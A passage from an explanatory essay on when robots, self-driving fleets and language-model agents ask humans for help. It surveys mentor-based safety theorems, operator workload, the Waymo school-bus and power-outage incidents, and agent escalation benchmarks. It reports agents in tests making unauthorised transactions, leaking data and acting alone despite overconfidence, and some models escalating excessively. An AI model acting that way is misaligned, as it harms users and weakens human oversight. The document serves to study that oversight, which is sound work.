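This model compares the learner with the mentor only on the inputs the learner encounters, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the mentor would have reached better states. In their extension to irreversible environments, Plaut and colleagues instead compare the total rewards the mentor and learner would get if they started in the same state and followed separate paths. Under this comparison, a learner that enters Hell in the Heaven or Hell problem has high regret if its mentor would have entered Heaven.

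The extension keeps the same basic algorithm, which follows a learned policy in familiar states and asks in unfamiliar ones. The earlier guarantee holds for every possible $\mu$ that satisfies local generalisation, including one that treats leaving the mentor's likely path as the catastrophe. If the regret in the catastrophe problem is at most $R$, the total loss of reward over $T$ steps is at most $(T+1)R$, because each step can lose at most 1. In this version, $R$ shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, so the total regret grows as

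$$T \times T^{-1/(2n+2)} = T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

The number of requests grows with the same exponent. Because the exponent is below 1, the average regret per step and the request rate both approach zero.

They approach it extremely slowly. With $n = 10$, the exponent is 21/22, and the average regret falls as $T^{-1/22}$, apart from a logarithmic factor that makes it slower still. Halving the average regret takes $2^{22}$, or about four million, times as many steps. If the arm needed an hour to reach some level of average regret, it would need almost 480 years to halve it. Ten is also a small number for a robot, since describing an arm with six joints already takes six numbers, and the gripper and the glass need more.

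This happens because the learner has to make requests across the whole space of states. Ten points along each of ten dimensions make ten billion combinations. Demonstrations could supply an initial data set, which Plaut and colleagues expect could improve the bounds considerably because the learner would not have to ask about states the data already covered.

The theorem also requires the learner to measure the distance between states perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar states. Nobody has built one, and Plaut and colleagues do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use. They prove that, if these conditions hold, a learner can earn high reward and gradually stop asking for help, even when some mistakes are permanent.

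### Bayesian learners with a mentor

In two earlier results, the learner starts with a list of possible worlds and updates the probability of each from experience. It does not need a measure of similarity.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) assumes finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and that one of the hypotheses is true. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the advisor, which is Kosoy's term for the mentor. The paper also assumes that the advisor never enters a *trap*, a state that permanently lowers the reward the learner can achieve, and that in every state she has at least a small chance of taking a best action.

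At regular intervals, the learner picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis it has not yet ruled out implies that the advisor would never take that action in the current state. If one does, the learner lets the advisor act instead. As long as the learner has not ruled out the true hypothesis, any action that passes this check is one the advisor might take, so it cannot lead into a trap.

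Unlike Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy compares the learner with the best possible policy, so the learner can end up better than its advisor. Average regret falls as $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. Halving the regret therefore takes a horizon 16 times as long, and the number of requests over that horizon doubles.

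However, the bound also grows as the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. With 100 hypotheses, this factor is 1,000. Even if all its other factors equal 1, the bound gives no guarantee until the horizon exceeds a trillion steps. A realistic description of a workshop would need far more than 100 hypotheses.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow a countably infinite list of possible worlds, provided it contains the true one. What happens next may depend on the entire history, so no state ever has to recur. The learner adds worlds to a set, most probable first, until their combined probability exceeds $\beta$. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the worlds in this set.

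Suppose the learner assigns probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02 to four worlds. A new kind of push earns 0.9 in the first world, 0.8 in the second and 0.1 in the third, while a familiar push earns 0.5 in all of them. With $\beta = 0.85$, the learner considers only the first two worlds and chooses the new push. With $\beta = 0.95$, it also considers the third and chooses the familiar one.

Such a learner would rarely discover anything by itself, so it sometimes asks the mentor to act. To decide when, it picks a world and a model of the mentor at random according to its beliefs, and calculates the reward the mentor would get there. If that reward exceeds the learner's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, the learner asks the mentor.

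Cohen and Hutter prove that the learner's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of asking approaches zero. They also prove that, for any event in a chosen class, the designers can set $\beta$ high enough to make the probability that the learner is the first to cause it as small as they want. For example, if no glass has ever broken, the learner will probably not break the first one, though the mentor might. The designers don't have to define a broken glass for this to hold.

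However, nobody can carry out the calculation in general, and the theorems set no limit on how long the learner takes to match the mentor or stop asking. Too much pessimism can also be harmful. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett in 2003 in which maximising the worst-case return did more harm than good. Their reward guarantee compares the learner with the mentor only from the situation the learner has already reached, so it does not count earlier mistakes. The separate safety result protects against those.

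| Result | Assumptions about the world | Assumptions about the mentor | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, catastrophe only | Learner can measure how similar inputs are | Fixed policy from a known, learnable class | Total extra risk of catastrophe and request rate approach zero |
| Plaut and colleagues, irreversible environments | The same, with states that depend on earlier actions | The same | Average regret against the mentor and request rate approach zero |
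| Kosoy | Finite states, actions and hypotheses, one of them true | Never enters traps and sometimes acts optimally | Average regret against the best policy approaches zero, with few requests |
| Cohen and Hutter | Countable list of worlds that contains the true one | Policy on a countable list | Reward at least matches the mentor's in the limit, and the learner probably causes no unprecedented event in the chosen class |

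In all four results, the mentor supplies an action instead of judging one that the learner proposes. Cohen and Hutter point out that this is an advantage because a person may fail to recognise that an unfamiliar sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if she would never carry it out herself. The theorems also assume that the mentor responds before anything else happens, in any state the learner reaches and however many times it has already asked.

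## What happens after the request: response time, workload and human error

A real operator needs time to answer, may already be helping another robot, and sometimes gives the wrong answer.

### From the warning to the return of control

Suppose the arm has pushed a glass of acid to within 2 cm of the edge when its risk estimate crosses the threshold. It stops and sounds a tone. The operator, who is sorting parts at another bench, looks up after 2 seconds. She takes 6 more seconds to work out from the camera image where the glass is, and another 4 to decide to push it left. She uses a joystick to push it, checks that it is standing steadily and returns control to the arm. In total, 12 seconds pass before she moves the glass, and she spends half of that time understanding the scene.

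The arm can safely wait those 12 seconds because a glass on a table stays where it is. This gives the arm a *safe holding state*, a condition it can maintain until the answer arrives. A car on a motorway at 30 metres per second covers 360 metres in the same time. If it can't stop safely, it has to predict the danger at least 12 seconds ahead, when the evidence is weaker than it will be 2 seconds ahead. It will either ask about many situations that would have resolved themselves or miss some that develop late.

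Companies that run driverless vehicles try to give them a holding state. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), one of seven companies' replies to questions from US Senator Edward Markey, says that an Aurora truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody responds to its request for help. But a stopped vehicle can endanger other people. In Austin, a police officer responding to a mass shooting had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo robotaxi, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*, which adds that first responders have stepped in on at least six similar occasions.

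The operator's role also differs between designs. In *remote driving*, the operator takes the controls, so she needs a fast connection and a full picture of the surroundings. In *remote assistance*, she supplies information or advice while the software keeps driving. Of the seven companies, only Tesla allows its operators to drive a vehicle in traffic. In its reply, Tesla says that they do so only as a last resort, that they take over only when the vehicle is stopped or nearly stopped, and that they can drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped vehicle onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but says nobody has used it outside training.

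Answering a question takes an operator less effort than driving, and the software can still brake for a pedestrian while it waits for her answer. However, she may see only the part of the scene that the question is about, and her answer can set a safely stopped vehicle moving.

### How quickly and how reliably people respond

Most measurements of response time come from driving simulators, where a car signals the driver to take over. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 such studies in 2019. Drivers took over after about 2.7 seconds on average, but the averages for individual experiments ranged from under 1 second to almost 20. People responded faster when the situation was urgent or when they had already been through one takeover. They were slower if they were holding a phone or looking at something else.

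Takeover times varied most in the conditions where the average was slowest, so a designer who allows only for the average driver leaves out many people in those conditions. These times also measure only how long the driver takes to first act, and a driver can grab the wheel within 3 seconds without knowing why the car handed over. In a later meta-analysis, Weaver and DeLucia looked at the quality of takeovers as well as their timing. They found that other tasks made takeovers worse, especially tasks that need the same senses or movements as driving. They found only weak evidence that more warning time helps.

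A remote operator starts with less information than a driver, since she can't feel the vehicle move and may never have seen the street. I would treat the 2.7 seconds as a lower limit on her response time.

Watching continuously avoids the delay of calling someone, but people do it badly. In a 1948 experiment, Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour. Human-gated training of a good policy creates similar conditions. In the HIRL calculation, an overseer of a well-behaved Pong program would wait almost a day on average for each dangerous action.

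Operators at the seven companies mostly wait for requests instead of watching the road, which removes some of this problem. The companies manage the rest through working hours, which vary widely. May Mobility requires a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora's operators work 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks. The replies include no error rates to show which arrangement works better.

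False alarms also affect how often people respond. In a 1995 study by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, participants worked on a main task while alarms of varying reliability went off. Most participants' response rates roughly matched the share of alarms that were genuine, so they responded to about 75% of alarms when 75% were genuine and about 25% when 25% were.

In the previous section's example, only 4.5% of the arm's requests were necessary. That is far outside the range Bliss and colleagues tested, but if operators behaved the same way at that rate, they would attend to about 4 of the 95 dangerous decisions the detector caught. Engineers can keep operators from ignoring a request by making the arm wait for an answer, but it is harder to prevent a bored operator from pressing the button that was right the last 20 times. The probability $r$ that the person errs therefore depends partly on how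 often the system asks.

### How many operators a fleet needs

Suppose 100 vehicles each ask for help once an hour on average, at random moments, and an answer takes one minute on average. That makes 100 minutes of work per hour, so one operator can't keep up. Two operators have 120 minutes between them, which covers the average workload, but some vehicles still have to wait because several sometimes ask within the same minute.

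In the standard model of such a queue, the length of answers also varies randomly, with many short ones and a few long ones. With $k$ operators who can each answer $m$ requests per hour, and $q$ requests arriving per hour, the average wait before an operator becomes free is

$$W = \frac{P_{\text{busy}}}{km - q}$$

where $P_{\text{busy}}$ is the probability that every operator is busy when a request arrives. With two operators, $P_{\text{busy}}$ is about 0.76 and $km - q$ is $120 - 100 = 20$, so $W$ is 0.038 hours, or 136 seconds.

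| Operators | Share of time each is busy | Average wait | Requests that wait over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 136 seconds | 54% |
| 3 | 56% | 13 seconds | 8% |
| 4 | 42% | 3 seconds | 1% |

Adding a third operator cuts the wait to a tenth of what it is with two, although each operator is then idle almost half the time. A manager who tries to keep everyone busy would remove the third operator, and most vehicles would then wait over a minute. After the wait, the operator still needs time to understand the scene and answer.

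These figures depend on vehicles asking independently of each other. If something makes all 100 ask at once, and each answer takes exactly a minute, three operators need 34 minutes to answer them all. The average vehicle waits about 16 minutes instead of 13 seconds. With six operators, the average wait is still about 8 minutes.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point and that Waymo cars froze mid-ride.

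Waymo's vehicles treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. A spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some answers came late, and the waiting vehicles added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service and had its vehicles park.

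The rule had worked in smaller outages. Asking for confirmation at an unusual junction is little burden when one vehicle does it, and Waymo had adopted the practice early on, out of caution. It failed because a single outage led vehicles all over the city to send the same request. As the fleet grows, such an event produces more requests at once, while the number of operators on duty is based on ordinary demand.

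Stanford CIS, a law-school centre that studies technology policy, notes that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the street could require moving particular vehicles first. An operator who answers requests in order of arrival may spend a minute helping a car that still can't move, while the request from the car blocking it goes unanswered.

Waymo responded by giving its whole fleet information about regional outages so that vehicles can cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces the backlog of requests, but it also removes a human check at junctions where a vehicle was previously uncertain. Zoox told the senator that it monitors how busy its operators are and, if necessary, brings in more of them, transfers work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available.

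### Choosing which robot to help first

When more robots need help than there are operators, the system has to choose which robots get it. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for robots that share one policy and learn from every intervention. At each step, the software gives every robot a priority score. It assigns a free operator to the unassisted robot with the highest score, but a robot with a score of zero gets no help even if an operator is free. Once an operator takes control of a robot, she stays with it for a minimum time, which prevents rapid switching between robots.

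The team's own scoring rule, C.U.R., ranks robots by three criteria in order. Robots that have broken a constraint and can't continue, such as a walking robot that has fallen over, come first because they do nothing until someone resets them. Robots in unfamiliar states, as measured by uncertainty, come next, followed by robots with a high estimated risk of breaking a constraint. At the start of training, the rule reverses part of this order and leaves fallen robots where they are. The policy is still poor then, so operators achieve more by showing a few robots what to do than by picking up many that will soon fall again.

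Hoque and colleagues measure success by the *return on human effort*:

$$\text{ROHE} = \frac{M}{N} \cdot \frac{\text{total reward}}{1 + \text{total human time}}$$

where $M$ is the number of people and $N$ the number of robots. If 10 people spend 999 steps helping 100 robots that earn 5,000 in total, the return is $0.1 \times 5{,}000 / 1{,}000 = 0.5$.

They compared C.U.R. with four other rules, including fleet versions of EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, on 100 simulated robots. The tasks were walking on two legs, walking on four and turning a cube in a robot hand. C.U.R.'s return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of the other rules. They also ran a physical test in which two people helped four robot arms over the internet to push blocks.

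The result shows that productivity depends heavily on the choice of whom to help. It is less informative about safety, because the measure counts a fall only as lost reward and time spent on the reset. The measure can even favour neglect, since a fleet that earned only 100 without any help would score 10 in the example above, 20 times as much as the fleet that earned 5,000. Hoque and colleagues mention minimising constraint violations as an alternative goal for safety-critical settings.

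With that goal, the order of priorities would change. If several arms are pushing glasses, C.U.R. generally sends the operator to sweep up a fallen glass before she helps an arm that is about to drop one, even though the broken glass can wait. The minimum time per robot is also a problem because an operator who has just started on a harmless case can't leave it when another arm gets into danger.

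### The school bus in Austin

A quick answer can still be wrong. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and two folding stop signs were extended from its side. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes what followed.

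An empty Waymo vehicle was the first to stop for an oncoming school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before an operator in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, without a crash.

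In this case the detector worked, and the vehicle asked for help in time while holding in a safe state. If it had reached no one and stayed where it was, it would have obeyed the law. The request made things worse because it led the vehicle to leave that safe state.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Its account does not cover why the operator said "No", what she could see, or whether the passing cars influenced her.

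Operator error is also only part of Waymo's trouble with school buses. A month earlier, the company had recalled its software because vehicles that had stopped for a bus could set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its stop arm, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had fixed the defect. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said every vehicle had the new software. The number of violations that involved a remote operator is not public.

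Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News that its vehicles safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week and do better than human drivers (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). The safety engineer Koopman disputes this and roughly estimates that they may be ten times worse at this task (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). He also says Waymo could have taken measures that do not rely on a remote answer, such as putting safety drivers in the vehicles, using bus-tracking software to keep them away from stopped buses, or stopping operations during school-bus hours. The school district asked Waymo to stop operating during those hours, and Waymo refused.

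### What the Senate inquiry found

Senator Edward J. Markey began asking companies about their remote operators in February 2026. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), published in March, says that none of the seven companies would disclose how often operators help their vehicles. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is not relevant to judging its system, because the vehicle resolves the vast majority of them itself before anyone answers. It also called the figures a trade secret.

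Without these figures, nobody outside the companies can calculate an interruption rate. Staffing levels give only a loose upper limit. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 operators are on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which drive over 4 million miles a week. If each answer takes 10 seconds and the operators work without pause, they could answer about 4.2 million questions a week, or roughly one per mile, but the real rate could be a tenth or a thousandth of that.

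Motional reported that about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. This shows that the software has learned to get around these obstacles, but the total number of requests may not have fallen.

Much of the Senate report concerns operators abroad. About half of Waymo's operators are in the Philippines and hold Philippine rather than American driving licences. Waymo replied that it trains them on local road rules and reserves the most complex emergencies for a team in the United States. The report also criticises connection delays. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Averages across all the companies that answered ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds.

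A quarter-second delay matters a lot to someone steering a moving car, but much less to someone answering a question about a stopped one, because reading the question and looking at the scene takes several seconds. The Austin operator was in Michigan, so a long connection to Asia cannot explain that mistake.

The report's strongest point is that all seven companies claimed their software would reject dangerous advice, yet the Austin vehicle followed such advice. School Bus Fleet reports that Markey is preparing legislation on remote operators and has asked NHTSA to investigate further.

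### Designing the question and checking the answer

The Austin question combined two others, whether the object was a school bus and whether its signals were on. An operator would answer "No" if she thought the bus was an ordinary coach, or if she recognised it as a school bus but thought its signals were off. She could also press "No" by mistake. The vehicle could not distinguish between these cases. Separate questions would show which part she disagreed with, and a third choice, "can't tell", would give her an accurate answer when the picture is unclear. KnowNo includes a similar option for the same reason.

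The wording of the request also determines which mistake is dangerous. A careless "No" releases the vehicle if the question is whether it must keep waiting, but only prolongs the wait if the operator is asked to confirm that the lights are off and the stop arms folded in. It makes sense to require a deliberate positive answer before any system leaves a safe holding state. This causes more delay when operators are overloaded, as in the power cut.

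The operator should see the information she needs to make her judgment. A still image may catch a flashing light between flashes, so a question about signals needs a few seconds of video. Zoox's tool gives operators the vehicle's visual and audio input and its intended actions. Motional's vehicles send a proposed plan for approval. A proposed plan helps the operator answer faster, but it also makes her more likely to agree with it, particularly if nearly all earlier plans were fine. An interface could avoid this by having her describe the scene before it displays the plan.

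Pressure to answer quickly also influences operators. Waymo says in its reply that it measures them on correctness and handling time. It records handling time for every request, but supervisors check correctness on a sample, which may contain few requests involving school buses. When an operator makes a mistake, Waymo immediately withdraws her certification and retrains her.

A second operator can catch some errors. If each operator is wrong 1 time in 100 and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong 1 time in 10,000. Checking every request twice would double the work in the staffing example to 200 minutes per hour, more than three operators can do. Checking only the answers that let a vehicle move again after stopping near something like a school bus would take less work. The second operator should not see the first answer and should have a different camera view, because two people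 looking at the same poor image are likely to make the same mistake.

A vehicle can easily refuse bad advice when it detects the danger itself. Waymo describes a vehicle that delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. But a vehicle asks about a school bus because it cannot tell whether the signals are on, so it may have no good basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

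It can still treat the answer as evidence instead of as an order. Suppose the vehicle's own sensors put the probability that the signals are on at 70%, and operators are wrong 1 time in 100 whichever answer is correct. After a "No", the probability becomes

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.01}{0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.99} \approx 0.023$$

or about 1 in 43. If the designers accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 of passing a bus that is loading children, the vehicle should stay where it is and ask again. A second, independent "No" would lower the probability to about 1 in 4,200, and the vehicle could go. If operators are really wrong 1 time in 20, two such answers still leave a risk of about 1 in 156, so the rule protects children only if someone has measured how often operators get this particular question wrong.

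## Language-model agents that ask before acting

A program that works on a computer can usually wait for an answer without harming anyone, whereas a stopped vehicle can block a street. Many such programs are now *language-model agents*. A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, so that some of the text it produces runs a command, sends an email or pays for something. The agent's state is everything it has read and written, and its action is the next piece of text. Developers also apply both safety measures to these agents, training them on demonstrations before reinforcement learning and having them ask a person before certain actions.

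### What a demonstration start changes

Behaviour cloning of a language model is usually called *supervised fine-tuning*. People or other models write examples of good responses, and training makes those responses more probable. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for results, such as a correct answer or a finished task.

Two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025 show the effect of the examples. Both started from the same language model, which had already learned to predict text. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning straight away, rewarding it for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems and for keeping to a set format. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. However, its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages, which did not reduce its reward as long as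 the answer was right.

For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on a few thousand examples of long, readable reasoning. It then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language, followed by more fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. R1's reasoning was much easier to read, and it scored 79.8% in the competition. The two models also differ in their later training, so the examples probably explain only part of the improvement. DeepSeek used the examples to get readable reasoning and a steadier start to training, and did not give safety as a purpose.

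How often a model asks questions before reinforcement learning begins affects whether it learns to ask, because training can only reward questions the model produces. Suppose the model asks about an ambiguous request 1 time in 1,000, and training samples 16 attempts at each request. The chance that any of the 16 contains a question is about 1.6%, so for almost every request, training has no question to reward. If demonstrations raise the rate of asking to 1 in 10, the chance rises to about 81%.

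### Rewarding the right questions

An agent can ask for information missing from a request, such as which of two folders the user means. It can also ask for permission, such as whether it may delete a folder, which leaves the decision with the user. Research on training agents to ask has mostly dealt with missing information.

*SpeakRL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train language models to ask clarifying questions. Its data set contains 25,000 synthetic conversations about tasks. Some of the tasks are ambiguous, and the clarifying exchanges in those conversations are marked. The rewards depend on when the agent asks and what it asks, and a second language model judges the quality of each question. The trained agent's success rate was 80% higher than the original model's and about 5% higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4, a widely used commercial model. Success here means finishing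 the task, so these results do not show whether asking questions prevents harm.

If the reward for asking a question depends only on the question's quality, an agent would learn to ask good questions even when the request is already clear. Suppose a finished task earns 1 and a well-phrased question earns 0.2. The agent earns 1.2 by asking about a clear request before completing it, and only 1 by completing it without asking. If a question earns 0.2 when the request is ambiguous and loses 0.2 when it is clear, the expected reward for asking is positive only when the agent puts the chance of ambiguity above one half.

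That threshold is the same whether a wrong guess would pick the wrong font or delete the wrong folder. Under the earlier cost rule, it should be lower when the possible harm is greater. Without that adjustment, the penalties can train an agent to stay silent when it should ask, as they can with the robot arm.

### "Act or Escalate?"

Before training an agent to ask, it helps to know when it asks already. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, measured this for eight language models from four families. The models had to predict recorded human decisions or behaviour in four areas:

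- whether a hotel guest would keep or cancel a booking
- whether a lender would approve a loan
- whether readers would label a comment on Wikipedia toxic
- which of two films a viewer would rate higher

In each trial, the model first made a prediction. It then saw that prediction and chose whether to act on it or *escalate*, which means leaving the decision to a person. In most trials, the prompt also stated the accuracy of predicting from one feature of the case, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. This let the researchers vary how reliable a prediction should seem and see how the model's choice changed.

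The earlier cost rule determines when the model should escalate. Here the person is treated as never wrong, because the recorded human decision is defined as correct. If a wrong action is four times as bad as an escalation, the model should therefore escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 75%.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates to find what they call its implicit threshold, the stated accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. The prompt gave no costs in these trials.

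| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if the prompt stated 100% accuracy. Neither model size nor family predicted the threshold. The thresholds of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, which come from the same developer, differ by 38 percentage points, so a company that swaps one for the other could unintentionally change how often its agent asks. The threshold is a rough summary because several models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as the stated accuracy rose.

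The researchers then removed the accuracy statement and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalation rate. The average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. The estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looks well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But its estimate was up to 27 points too high on toxic comments and up to 38 points too low on loans, so a test on loans alone would have made it look too cautious.

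The same overconfidence does more damage when errors are more serious. Suppose a model overestimates its accuracy by 10 percentage points and each escalation carries a loss of 1. If an error carries a loss of 4, the model may act alone when its true accuracy is 70%, for an expected loss of 1.2. If an error carries a loss of 50, the model should escalate whenever its true accuracy is below 98%, but it will act alone at 90%, for an expected loss of 5.

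A fifth data set consisted of questions about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. The six models tested escalated 68% to 98% of these cases when given the accuracy statement, which made little difference to the rates.

### What improved the decisions

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tried two changes to the prompt. One stated that a wrong action is four times as bad as an escalation, and the other let the model reason longer before answering. The researchers counted a decision as correct if it followed the 75% rule, given the accuracy stated in the prompt.

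| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Telling Qwen3.5-9B the costs barely helped unless it could also reason about them. More reasoning without the stated costs improved its predictions but also made it escalate less often, so its escalation decisions were no better.

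Supervised fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. At a stated accuracy of 91%, a ratio of 4 gives 0.36, so the model should act, while a ratio of 20 gives 1.8, so it should escalate. After training, the model made the right choice in at least 98% of cases on every data set, including the film ratings left out of training, and with every wording of the costs.

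However, the fine-tuned model learned the arithmetic but not how to estimate its own reliability. When the researchers removed the accuracy statement, it made up a figure, typically between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from that. Its score fell to about 84% overall and to between 48% and 68% at a cost ratio of 4, where the choice depends most on the exact accuracy. An agent about to delete a folder is seldom told its chance of being right, so the hardest part of the problem, estimating that chance, remains unsolved.

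### When the helper is not the user

An agent can also ask a stronger model, which answers in seconds and doesn't get bored. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies a small model that can hand over to a larger one partway through an answer. If the only alternative is to finish alone, the small model should hand over at step $t$ of $T$ when

$$B_t < q - \frac{\gamma}{L} + \frac{(T-t)\,\kappa}{L}$$

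Here $B_t$ is the estimated chance that the small model's finished answer will be right, $q$ is the same chance for the larger model, $\gamma$ is the penalty for handing over, $L$ is the penalty for a wrong answer and $\kappa$ is the penalty for each further step. Suppose $q$ is 0.9, $\gamma$ is a tenth of $L$, and the penalties for all the steps of the small model's answer also add up to a tenth of $L$. The small model should then hand over at the beginning if its chance of being right is below 90%, but at the end only if that chance is below 80%, because it has no steps left to take.

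The rule needs a good estimate of $B_t$. Shaikh trains the estimate on past attempts instead of reading it directly from the model's confidence in each word, because models are often confidently wrong. In a test on programming tasks, a model with 1.5 billion parameters could hand over to one with 7 billion. At equal cost, handing over midway did better than deciding whether to hand over after a complete answer. The test confirmed two of Shaikh's three preregistered predictions.

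A larger model may write better code, but it lacks information about which folder the user wants to keep and has no authority to let the agent delete one. It can therefore replace a person only when the agent asks for help because it lacks skill.

In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) count both people and tools as *support*. They ask whether support would have improved the result, which depends on the helper as well as the agent. Their *missed-support error* measures how often the agent acted alone when support would have helped. If support would have helped in 50 of 1,000 tasks and the agent asked for it in 45 of those 50, the error is 10%. Needless requests don't affect this error, but all requests count toward a separate measure, the *support rate*.

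The method adds oversight to a finished agent rather than training one. A score estimates how likely support is to help, and the agent always asks when the score is above a threshold. Below the threshold, it still asks occasionally at random, which is safe in that it only adds requests. These extra requests show whether the agent should ask in low-scoring cases, since the benefit of support can be observed only when the agent receives it. If the agent asks in 5% of low-scoring cases, the software counts each one in which support helped as 20 cases when it adjusts the threshold.

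Kiyani and colleagues tested this method with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on medical diagnosis, household planning, mathematics and questions about tables. The method called for support far less often than the model did when deciding for itself, with a similar or lower missed-support error. For dangerous actions, this error measure has the same weakness as KnowNo's guarantee, because it gives a missed chance to improve a cleaning plan the same weight as a missed warning about a deleted database.

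### How often agents ask before consequential actions

OpenAI trains its agents to ask the user before actions such as completing a purchase or sending an email. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked in 91.0% of the test cases where it should have. OpenAI calls this an underestimate caused by limits of the test. The rate was higher for the most serious actions, at 100% for financial transactions and for changing who can access a document, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

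OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports scores of 1.00 for confirming financial transactions, 0.98 for high-stakes communication and 0.94 for confirmations in general. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 also scored 0.94 in general. If this is again the share of cases in which the model asked when it should have, a model scoring 0.94 fails to ask, on average, before three of every 50 actions that require confirmation. The scores don't measure how often the model asks needlessly.

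OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports outcomes as well as the agents' questions. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, where every task could be completed safely. It tested them with and without a *confirmation policy*, instructions that tell the agent when it must stop for the user's approval. The table shows how often things went wrong for Astra and for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

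| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the outcomes tested | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leak of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy more than halved Sol's rate of bad outcomes but made little difference to Astra's, which training had already lowered. Astra's data leaks hardly changed with the policy, perhaps because an agent that doesn't realise it is sharing something private has no reason to stop. OpenAI designed the tests to be difficult, so the rates don't indicate how often these things happen in ordinary use. All of these figures come from OpenAI's tests of its own products.

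### How people supervise a coding agent

By default, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code originally asked the user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with about 750 sessions of experience.

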